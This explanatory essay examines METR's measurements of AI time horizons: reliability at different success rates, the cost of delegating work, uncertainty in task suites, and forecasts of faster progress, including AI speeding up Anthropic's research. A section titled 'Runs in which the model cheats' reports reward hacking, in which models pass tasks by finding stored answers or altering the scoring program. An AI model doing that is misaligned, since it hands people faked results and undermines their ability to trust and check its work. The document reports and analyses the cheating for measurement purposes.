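As long as β stays the same, doubling a model's 50% horizon also doubles its horizons at all other success rates. The fivefold gap then delays when models reach a given horizon at the higher success rate, but doesn't prevent it. Ord quotes early METR estimates that 50% horizons double every 212 days and 80% horizons every 213 days.

Closing a fivefold gap takes about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5). The table shows the delay for the example model at the four doubling times used earlier.

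| Doubling time | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 16 months | 25 months | 4.4 years |
| 131 days | 10 months | 16 months | 2.8 years |
| 110 days | 8 months | 13 months | 2.3 years |
| 89 days | 7 months | 11 months | 1.9 years |

Ord used his half-life curve and a doubling time of seven months to estimate that AI would reach 80 per cent success about one year after it reached 50 per cent on tasks of the same length. The delay would be about two years for 90 per cent and four years for 99. Each further nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, would add about two years.

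The actual 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview gives a more direct estimate. It is 3.1 hours, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 to 207 days, models would reach an 80% horizon of a full workday four to nine months after April 2026, between August 2026 and early 2027. Naam puts the current horizon at 4 hours instead, which would make the date only about seven weeks earlier at 131 days per doubling.

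These results weaken Marcus's claim that a 50% horizon is no evidence of reliability. Marcus himself notes that the 80% version of METR's graph has the same general shape at a lower level. So far, as models' 50% horizons have lengthened, their 80% horizons have too. His objection is stronger for 95% and 99% success rates because, as he rightly says, there are no data for them.

The two horizons may not keep growing at the same rate, though. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled about every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon about every 3.7. The 50% horizon went from about four times the 80% horizon to 5.6 times, which adds half a doubling to the delay. This widening could be noise, an effect of METR's new task suite, or a result of fitting both horizons with the same two numbers. If it is real and continues, the delay will keep growing.

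METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That is plausible for 90%. The trend will hold at 99% only if the random errors Hamilton describes also become rarer as models improve. Otherwise, a longer 50% horizon won't produce a longer 99% horizon, and the delays in the last column could be far too short.

### Giving a model an eight-hour task

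A model that fails half the time can still save work if someone checks its results. Suppose an engineer gives a model a task that would take her eight hours, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. She spends c hours checking the result and does the task herself if the model has failed. On average, she spends c + 0.5 × 8 = c + 4 hours, so she saves time if checking takes less than four hours.

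If a person delegates a task to an AI and does it herself whenever the AI fails, she saves time on average when c < p × t. Here t is the time the task would take her, p is the AI's success rate, and c is the time she spends writing the instructions and checking the result. If c is one hour for an eight-hour task, she spends five hours on average at a success rate of 50 per cent, and 2.6 hours at 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 35 per cent unaided success on the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours. At that rate, writing the instructions and checking the result of an eight-hour task would have to take less than 2.8 hours in total for her to save time.

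The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. If her one-hour check misses a fifth of them, she redoes 40 per cent of the tasks and passes on faulty work in 10 per cent. This takes her 4.2 hours per task on average, plus a tenth of the time needed to deal with a missed failure later. She still saves time overall if the average missed failure takes less than 38 hours to deal with. That may be true of a bug that a colleague finds the next day, but it is unlikely to be true of an error that deletes a company's customer records. At a success rate of 98 per cent, the same check would miss faulty work in only 0.4 per cent of tasks, and she would still save time even if each missed failure took 1,700 hours to deal with.

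She could also run the model again after a failure, but a second run is less likely to succeed if the model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed the mixed tasks half the time, only a third of its failures would be on mixed tasks. A second run would then succeed one time in six, rather than the half expected if every run had an independent 50 per cent chance. With the same pattern on eight-hour tasks, a second run would save her 80 minutes on average, so it would be worthwhile only if checking took less than that.

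The same pattern helps someone who repeatedly gives the model similar tasks. Once she knows which ones it can do, she can delegate those and get a success rate far above 50%. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría that measured how consistently models succeed when they repeat a task. Requiring success on four out of four runs, instead of on a single run, shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard rate were constant, the factor would be four.

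Failed runs cost money too. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a rough calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life curve with the price of running models. It finds that the cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while the cost of human work rises only in proportion to length. Beyond a certain length, agents would cost more than people, and cheaper computing would barely change that length. With a half-life of eight hours, a company would pay for two runs per success on eight-hour tasks, four on 16-hour tasks and 32 on 40-hour tasks. But the exponential rise depends on a constant hazard rate, an assumption Ord has since abandoned. On the logistic curve, 40-hour tasks would need only five runs per success, averaged over many tasks.

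Checking and repairing a model's work on long tasks may be a bigger problem. Kwa writes in his note for METR that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. A model with a 40-hour horizon would save time on a 40-hour task only if someone could check the work in under 20 hours.

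## Measuring models on tasks longer than a workday

To establish that a model has a 40-hour horizon, METR needs tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. Its TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Thirty-one take eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five and relies on estimates for the other 26. In early 2026 the best models began to solve many of the long tasks, and METR's estimates of those models' horizons became much less certain.

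### Why the estimate comes loose

If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its fitted success curve falls to 50% at a task length beyond any in the data. That length depends on the curve's slope, which is estimated mainly from shorter tasks.

The invented model with four tasks shows how sensitive the result can become. Its improved version passed the eight-hour task in five of eight runs and had a horizon of about ten hours. The table below varies only the number of passes on that task. The last column adds a 100-hour task to the suite, which the model fails in all eight runs.

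| Passes on the eight-hour task | Horizon from the four tasks | Horizon with the 100-hour task added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 10 h | 5.4 h |
| 6 of 8 | 29 h | 6.6 h |
| 7 of 8 | about 620 h | 8.3 h |

One more pass nearly triples the horizon, and a second multiplies it by about 20. When the suite includes the 100-hour task, the same two passes raise the horizon by only about 50%, because the failures on that task force the curve to drop before 100 hours.

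METR has far more than four tasks, so a couple of runs matter much less, but its intervals show the same problem. On the first suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR then doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate. This restored some precision, but only for one generation of models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week after METR published the enlarged suite and solved some of its hardest tasks. When Lee looked up its interval in April, it ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours.

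METR's next frontier estimate, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was a horizon of 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The interval for Mythos is narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.6, despite that warning. METR computes its intervals by resampling its existing tasks, which include no 60-hour task, so the interval can't reflect how the model would do on one. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the human times. Including that uncertainty widens intervals by 14 per cent in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

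The lower end is easier to interpret because plenty of tasks are shorter than that. It is 8.5 hours for Mythos, just over a workday, and 5 hours for Opus 4.6. The Mythos result is therefore better evidence than the Opus 4.6 result that a model had reached a workday horizon on METR's tasks.

Marcus objects that Mythos exhausts METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, and that the tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right that an 80% horizon of about three hours is well within the suite's range, but the measurement is still imprecise. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, and other reasonable ways of fitting the same results differ by a factor of two.

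### Choices in the analysis

Those comparisons come from a note that METR published in March 2026, after it found the mistake in its fitting code. The note concentrates on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the edge of the suite, where the data constrain the curve least. Its horizon changes as follows:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate, February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
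| After the correction, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only and adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a model that solves most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake overstated the model's 50% horizon. It tended to understate the horizons of weak models. Growth therefore looked somewhat faster than it was, though the mistake changed recent horizons by 20 per cent at most.

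The third row is stranger, because improving Opus 4.6's results shortens its 50% horizon. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, for which logistic curves predict a success rate close to 100 per cent. The fitting method penalises confident errors heavily. A failure counts ten times as much against the curve when the predicted success rate is 99.9 per cent as when it is 50 per cent (the penalty is −log of the predicted probability of failure, so about 6.9 against 0.7). The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Without these failures, the 50% horizon falls to nine hours and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

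METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even trivial tasks have some chance of failure. Others use curves that approach 100% more slowly, or a simple moving average of success rates. The longest 50% horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 was about one and a half times the shortest, and the estimates for most other models varied less.

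METR compared prediction methods by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks and predicting a model's results on it from its results on the rest. The most accurate method used a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, which makes the 50% horizon the same multiple of the 80% horizon for all models. That method's accuracy is some evidence that the apparent growth in this multiple, from about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five for Mythos, is mostly noise.

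A handful of tasks can change the estimated horizon more than the choice of curve does. About 15 per cent of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five that remain from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10 per cent for most models. It cuts the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, nearly all of it because of the RE-Bench tasks. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its runs, depending on the task. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of the four and in 86 per cent of runs on the other.

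Such a jump on public problems could mean that the model had trained on them. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The note's explanation is that RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work in general. That seems plausible, but it doesn't make the 12-hour figure more reliable. If four or five problems that suit a model add almost five hours to its horizon, a suite with a different mix of long tasks would have given a quite different figure.

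Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. By comparing repeated baselines of the same task, METR found that 80 per cent of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's typical time. Researchers' estimates are less accurate, with 80 per cent within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out in the longest group, which includes some tasks only because someone overestimated their length. The average task in that group is therefore probably shorter than its label, which lengthens the measured horizons of models near the top of the suite's range.

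METR tried two corrections. The crude one counts every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, which lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. For the other, METR made 200 copies of the data with extra random errors in the human times, refitted the curve on each, repeated this for different amounts of noise, and extended the relationship back to zero noise. The fitted relationship implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 57 per cent. Dividing the original estimate by the same factor gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. But the effect of that much extra noise varied between copies, from no change to a 150 per cent increase, and METR warns against relying on the corrected numbers.

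METR gives eight noise-adjusted estimates for Opus 4.6, using different curves and including or excluding the public tasks. All are below eight hours, so models may not have reached a workday horizon in February 2026. If a model's true horizon was 5 hours 9 minutes, the lowest of the eight estimates, it was less than three months short of a workday at 131 days per doubling. Accounting for failed human attempts, another neglected source of error, makes horizons longer.

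These choices make little difference to the date of a workday horizon. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and tasks of similar length also differ in topic and messiness. A suite whose 20-hour tasks happen to be tidy will produce longer horizons than one with messy 20-hour tasks, whichever curve is fitted.

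### Runs in which the model cheats

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding the stored answers or changing the program that scores the result. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. For TH1.1, METR also revised or removed tasks that were easy to pass this way.

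The choice of how to score cheating used to make little difference to METR's estimates, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The first figure is a little over a workday, and the last is more than one and a half work months. The gap between them is 4.6 doublings, or nearly 17 months of progress at 110 days per doubling.

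Scoring cheating as failure gives the lowest horizon, and scoring it as success gives the highest. A third option, leaving those runs out, probably makes the estimate too high. Models are likely to cheat most on tasks they can't solve otherwise, so this option removes many likely failures, which tend to be on the long tasks that determine the upper end of the curve. Scoring every cheating run as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut had not been there.

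Someone who wants to hand over a day's work should use the lowest figure, because an engineer who receives faked test results has to do the job herself, and she loses more time if she doesn't notice at once. The higher figures are relevant to what the model could do if its developer trained it to stop cheating, though 11 hours and 270 hours are both poor guides to that.

Cheating also makes models harder to compare. If one developer's model cheats much more often than another's, the difference in their horizons under a strict rule that counts cheating as failure partly reflects how often they cheat rather than their ability to do long tasks. The trend then depends on which developer has the leading model at the time.

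### Longer tasks in the suite of November 2026

METR meant its next suite, TH2, to measure longer tasks. The suite is part of an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 on how much public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

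Tasks longer than a workday are difficult to find, partly because of what METR counts as one task. It treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants work that is harder to divide, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Many jobs that take a person a week are at least partly collections of smaller ones, so the longer a task is, the more carefully its designer has to check that it is a single piece of work.

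Timing people on such tasks is also expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its earlier baseliners, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $2,000 to $4,000. If about half of the attempts succeed, as on HCAST and RE-Bench, getting three successful attempts takes six tries and costs $12,000 to $24,000 per task. Thirty such tasks would cost $360,000 to $720,000. Some people would give up early, which would lower the total, but fewer would succeed than on shorter tasks, so more attempts would be needed. Tasks that take a work month would cost about four times as much.

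This makes estimates hard to avoid for very long tasks, and METR has little basis for judging how accurate they are. It found that most of its estimates fall within a factor of four, but it could check only tasks with both an estimate and a successful human attempt. TH1.1 has only five timed tasks of eight hours or more, so that check provides almost no evidence about week-long tasks. One cheaper approach is to have AI models estimate how long tasks would take, after calibrating their estimates against tasks that people have done. But if those calibration tasks take at most a day, an estimate of 40 hours would still be an extrapolation.

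Random errors in the estimates would partly cancel across a large set of tasks, but a shared error would not. Even if METR's researchers typically guessed 40 hours for projects that take 20 or 80, the projected date for reaching a work-week horizon would move by only one doubling time, which is less than four months at the 2026 pace.

The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes this figure from a report in The Information, which lists Astra as one of several recent models at that level. The figure fits the earlier trend. Growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would reach 45 hours by early September with a doubling time of 110 days, 36 hours with 131 days, and only 24 hours with the old doubling time of 207 days. The figure also fits Todd's conversion from a capabilities index,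 which gave 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available.

This agreement is encouraging. If models had failed almost every task longer than a day, the horizons near the edge of TH1.1 would have looked like an illusion, but apparently the models did not fail this way. Still, "about a work week" is a round number from a news report, too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of 110 days from one of 131. Faisal's headline that AI can now finish a week's worth of human work also omits the success rate, which is one half on METR's usual measure.

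### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also tested models on work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose such tasks because AI research depends on similar judgements, such as which experiments are worth running.

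Accounts of the first task conflict. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now, in METR's words, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement.

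The first two statements can both be true, because a design might be just good enough to count as competent work and still be of no use to an organisation that specialises in building evaluations. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with "borderline above", but that phrase is METR's own label and deserves more weight than a journalist's paraphrase. On this reading, models went from clearly inadequate designs to roughly acceptable ones in one year, but had not yet produced one that METR wanted to use.

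METR's staff are well placed to decide whether an evaluation would be useful to METR, but their judgment reflects one organisation's standards, and other researchers might be more or less demanding. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on the update. He welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

METR had already used similar tests in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments with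 ratings of their quality. METR was not paid for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit its draft of the summary, so the evaluation isn't fully independent evidence.

A model can't max out tests like the speedrun, because a faster training run is always possible in principle, but the results don't convert naturally into hours of human work. The ratings of evaluation designs convert even less well. A step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows the direction of progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it, because the distance between the labels has no unit. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

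Extending METR's trend line to a work month therefore gives a forecast for verifiable tasks only. For work that depends on judgement, there are so far only two or three ratings, which are rising but too few to establish a trend.

### Whether two suites can form one trend

The chart now combines results from three suites, and each change of suite can alter the line even if AI progress is perfectly steady. Another benchmark shows how large the effect could be. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and gets much longer horizons:

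| Model | METR's TH1.1 | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 h | 14.5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | 37.7 h |
| Growth in six months | 3.4-fold | 2.6-fold |

A chart that used METR's figure for GPT-5 and WeirdML's figure for Opus 4.6 would show a more than tenfold increase in six months. Neither set of tasks on its own shows an increase close to that, and the rest of the jump comes from switching tasks.

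METR is in a much better position to compare results across its suites because they overlap, and all 14 models with horizons on TH1.1 also have horizons on TH1. On TH1.1, the horizons of the GPT-4 models fell while those of newer models rose by varying amounts, so METR can't convert the old horizons to the new suite by multiplying them all by the same factor.

Only a small part of this came from the new software in which METR ran the models, and the change in tasks had a larger effect. METR tested five models on the old tasks in both setups. The horizon of Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 289 to 270 minutes, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old setup. When METR joined the old horizons of the earliest models to the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, though the straight line fitted slightly less well.

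The step to TH2 is harder in one respect, because the added tasks lie in a range of lengths that the older suites didn't cover. If difficulty for AI rises with human time at a different rate in that range, the trend will bend even if the pace of AI progress doesn't change. Fithian therefore recommends publishing diagnostic plots next to the horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. The November update has an appendix of diagnostics.

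Many of the longest new tasks may also be open-ended while the shorter ones are tidy, in which case a model's failures at 60 hours could be due to either length or openness. METR could separate the two effects by including tidy week-long tasks and open-ended tasks that take an hour. Timing people on the hour-long tasks would be much cheaper than on the week-long ones.

A joined trend is sound if enough models of intermediate strength have results on both suites. The suitable models have horizons between about one and eight hours, which roughly describes the frontier models of 2025. Weaker models such as GPT-4 would fail nearly all the long tasks, and newer models are too strong for TH1.1 to measure well. METR can use the intermediate models to place stronger and weaker ones on a common scale of ability. The order of the models and the general pace of progress should stay the same after the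 join, but the strongest models' horizons in hours are less certain because they depend on the estimated lengths of the new tasks.

Small changes in the doubling time are the least trustworthy part of these estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, to 131 days, when METR replaced the TH1 task suite with TH1.1. The November estimate of 110 days is another 16 per cent lower, but a change of suite could have produced that difference without any acceleration in AI progress.

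## Whether the rate of doubling can be expected to continue

METR's chart shows how fast time horizons have grown, but not why. According to Fithian, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared the chart with the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists can project that curve because they know what raises it and can measure how much fuel the world burns. Researchers have a much rougher idea of what lengthens time horizons, and AI companies keep most of the relevant figures secret.

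### What has driven the growth so far

At least four things have changed since 2019. Companies train their models with far more computing power (compute). They also use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, often ones a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The software that turns a model into an agent has improved, and people spend more on each agent run.

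The evidence is best for compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared OpenAI's research and training compute with the horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. That alone proves little, because almost everything in AI grew during those years. They therefore also compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where compute varies but training methods hardly differ. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families. However, the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were converted from scores on other benchmarks.

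From these results, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Compute grew at a similar rate, so the two contributed about equally to the long-run trend. But their effects are hard to separate. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms save more compute as models get larger, so better methods would have achieved less with less compute.

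Reinforcement learning is one of those methods, but its share of the growth is much less certain. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) attribute much of the recent growth to training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with any other change made that year.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested models on a version of the competition to train a small language model quickly, and its results allow a small comparison between changing the agent software and changing the model. Kimi K3 closed 46 per cent of a fixed gap in training efficiency with one agent program and 52 per cent with another. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in the same program raised the figure from 39 to 54 per cent. Changing the model made more difference than changing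 the software, although these are single best runs on one problem.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues turned the link with compute into a forecasting model. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute as well, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If compute and horizons have both grown at constant rates, it follows that:

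g_h = c × g_K

Here g_h is the growth rate of the horizon, g_K is the growth rate of compute for research and training, and c is a constant estimated from past data. If g_K fell by half, g_h would too, and a doubling time of 207 days would become 414.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In their model, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of its growth happens after compute growth slows.

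These dates start from the old trend, and models are now well ahead of it. At 110 or 131 days per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a work month in the first half of 2027, before the projected slowdown. The 80% horizon, which was 3.1 hours in April 2026, would reach that length in the first few months of 2028, at about the time OpenAI's compute growth is projected to slow. If the recent pace lasts another year, a compute slowdown will affect the 50% work-month date less than the dates for higher success rates and for tasks longer than a month.

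Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning could slow sooner. While reinforcement learning takes up a small part of the budget, a company can increase it much faster than its total compute. Suppose total compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 30 per cent over two years. The compute for reinforcement learning then grows almost 370-fold. In the next two years, with the share constant, it grows only 12-fold. If reinforcement learning caused the fast growth in horizons after 2024, that growth should return to roughly its earlier pace once the share stops rising. METR's November estimate of a 110-day doubling time does not yet show such a slowdown.

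Companies might also choose to slow down, which a fitted curve can't predict. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

### What an S-shaped curve can show

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit a plateau as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had put any such point far in the future.

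The disagreement comes from how each side measures errors. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimise errors in minutes. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of three minutes instead of two seconds would add almost nothing to their total error, so their fit depends mostly on models released since late 2024. Their curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, this comparison isn't fair, because METR did not choose its line to minimise errors in minutes.

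An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues' curve has its inflection point in June 2025, when frontier horizons were a little under two hours, so it implies a ceiling of less than four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which the study did not include, exceeded that ceiling before the study was published. It came out that November with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite.

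They also fitted a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. Basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. Their product grows almost exponentially until about July 2026, then plateaus unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. This model stayed close to METR's older trend, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 was far above its prediction too.

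But a higher ceiling remains possible. An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential. If the ceiling is L, a horizon of h is below the exponential by a fraction h/L. If progress stopped at a work month, a model with a 17-hour horizon would be only 10 per cent below the exponential, and one with a 40-hour horizon 24 per cent below. METR's estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the difference would become visible only when horizons reached about half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues say that the data can't rule out either shape and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

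### Curves that bend upwards

The argument for ever-shorter doubling times is that each doubling requires less new skill than the last. Someone who can plan and run a one-month project needs to learn little to run a two-month one. In a simple model, each doubling also requires a smaller cut in an agent's error rate. If the agent makes a fatal mistake in a fraction ε of its steps, it has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 69 steps. Cutting the rate by half a percentage point doubles the number, and the next doubling requires a cut of only a quarter of a point.

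If AI models' error rate fell by the same amount each year, the length of tasks they can complete would grow faster than exponentially and become infinite when errors disappeared. If the error rate instead halved at regular intervals, task length would grow exponentially. The growth rate therefore depends on whether the last few errors are harder to remove than the earlier ones. This reasoning also assumes that longer tasks contain more steps of the same kind, but a month-long project may need knowledge that no one-day task requires.

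*AI 2027* used a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and small changes in its assumptions have a large effect on the forecast. If the first doubling takes D days and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s, infinitely many doublings take D/s days in total. The table starts from Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling of 110 days. The percentages are example values of s, not the scenario's own settings.

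| Each doubling shorter by | Work month | Work year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | March 2027 | April 2028 | never |
| 5% | March 2027 | December 2027 | February 2032 |
| 10% | February 2027 | September 2027 | February 2029 |
| 15% | January 2027 | July 2027 | February 2028 |

The work-month dates differ by less than three months, too little to distinguish with METR's data, but the dates for an infinite horizon differ by four years, even without the first row. The current horizon doesn't appear in D/s, so if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 minutes instead of 12 hours, with the same doubling time, the curve would still reach infinity on the same day. A forecast made this way depends almost entirely on s, which nobody has measured.

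The scenario's curve was already too steep for the models of 2025, and Naam argues that OpenAI's agents, by the company's own record, fell further behind it between June and October 2026. This is evidence against that particular curve, but one with a smaller s could still be right.

### AI's help with AI research

Doubling times could also shrink because AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out of their main model but sketch an extension in which progress depends on researchers' labour as well as experiments. In a simple case where the two have equal weight, a one-time doubling of every researcher's output speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), but the gain fades as ideas become harder to find. Progress stays faster only if AI keeps raising researchers' output.

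It is hard to establish how much coding agents have raised researchers' output. In July, Kwa (2026) concluded that they had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In May, METR (2026) had called an Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

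Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers then investigated Anthropic from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They saw training and compute figures and the results of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

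In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

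METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help, instead of doubling. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gives these answers little weight.

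Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

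The economists Imas and Garicano replied that greater inputs may explain much of the acceleration. A company that hires more people, buys more data and runs more experiments should progress faster even if AI doesn't help its researchers. METR considered some of these explanations. In Rodriguez's summary, extra hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. However, METR's confident statement about compute concerns training, and experiments also use compute. Without more evidence, readers can't tell how much of the acceleration greater inputs explain.

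Rodriguez also reports a different reading of the test scores, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR got close to its original figure when it changed the statistical method, the benchmarks or the set of models, but those checks don't settle Ord's objection, which is about how to interpret one jump. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so the company may partly have been catching up.

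If horizons accelerated as much as the index, a 1.9-fold acceleration would cut the 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024 to about 47 days. METR's update two weeks later gave 110 days for public models. The two results are compatible, because the index includes three models that Anthropic has not released and because faster growth at one company may not show in the trend for the whole frontier. But METR's horizon estimates so far show no acceleration on this scale. The release of those three models will allow a better test.

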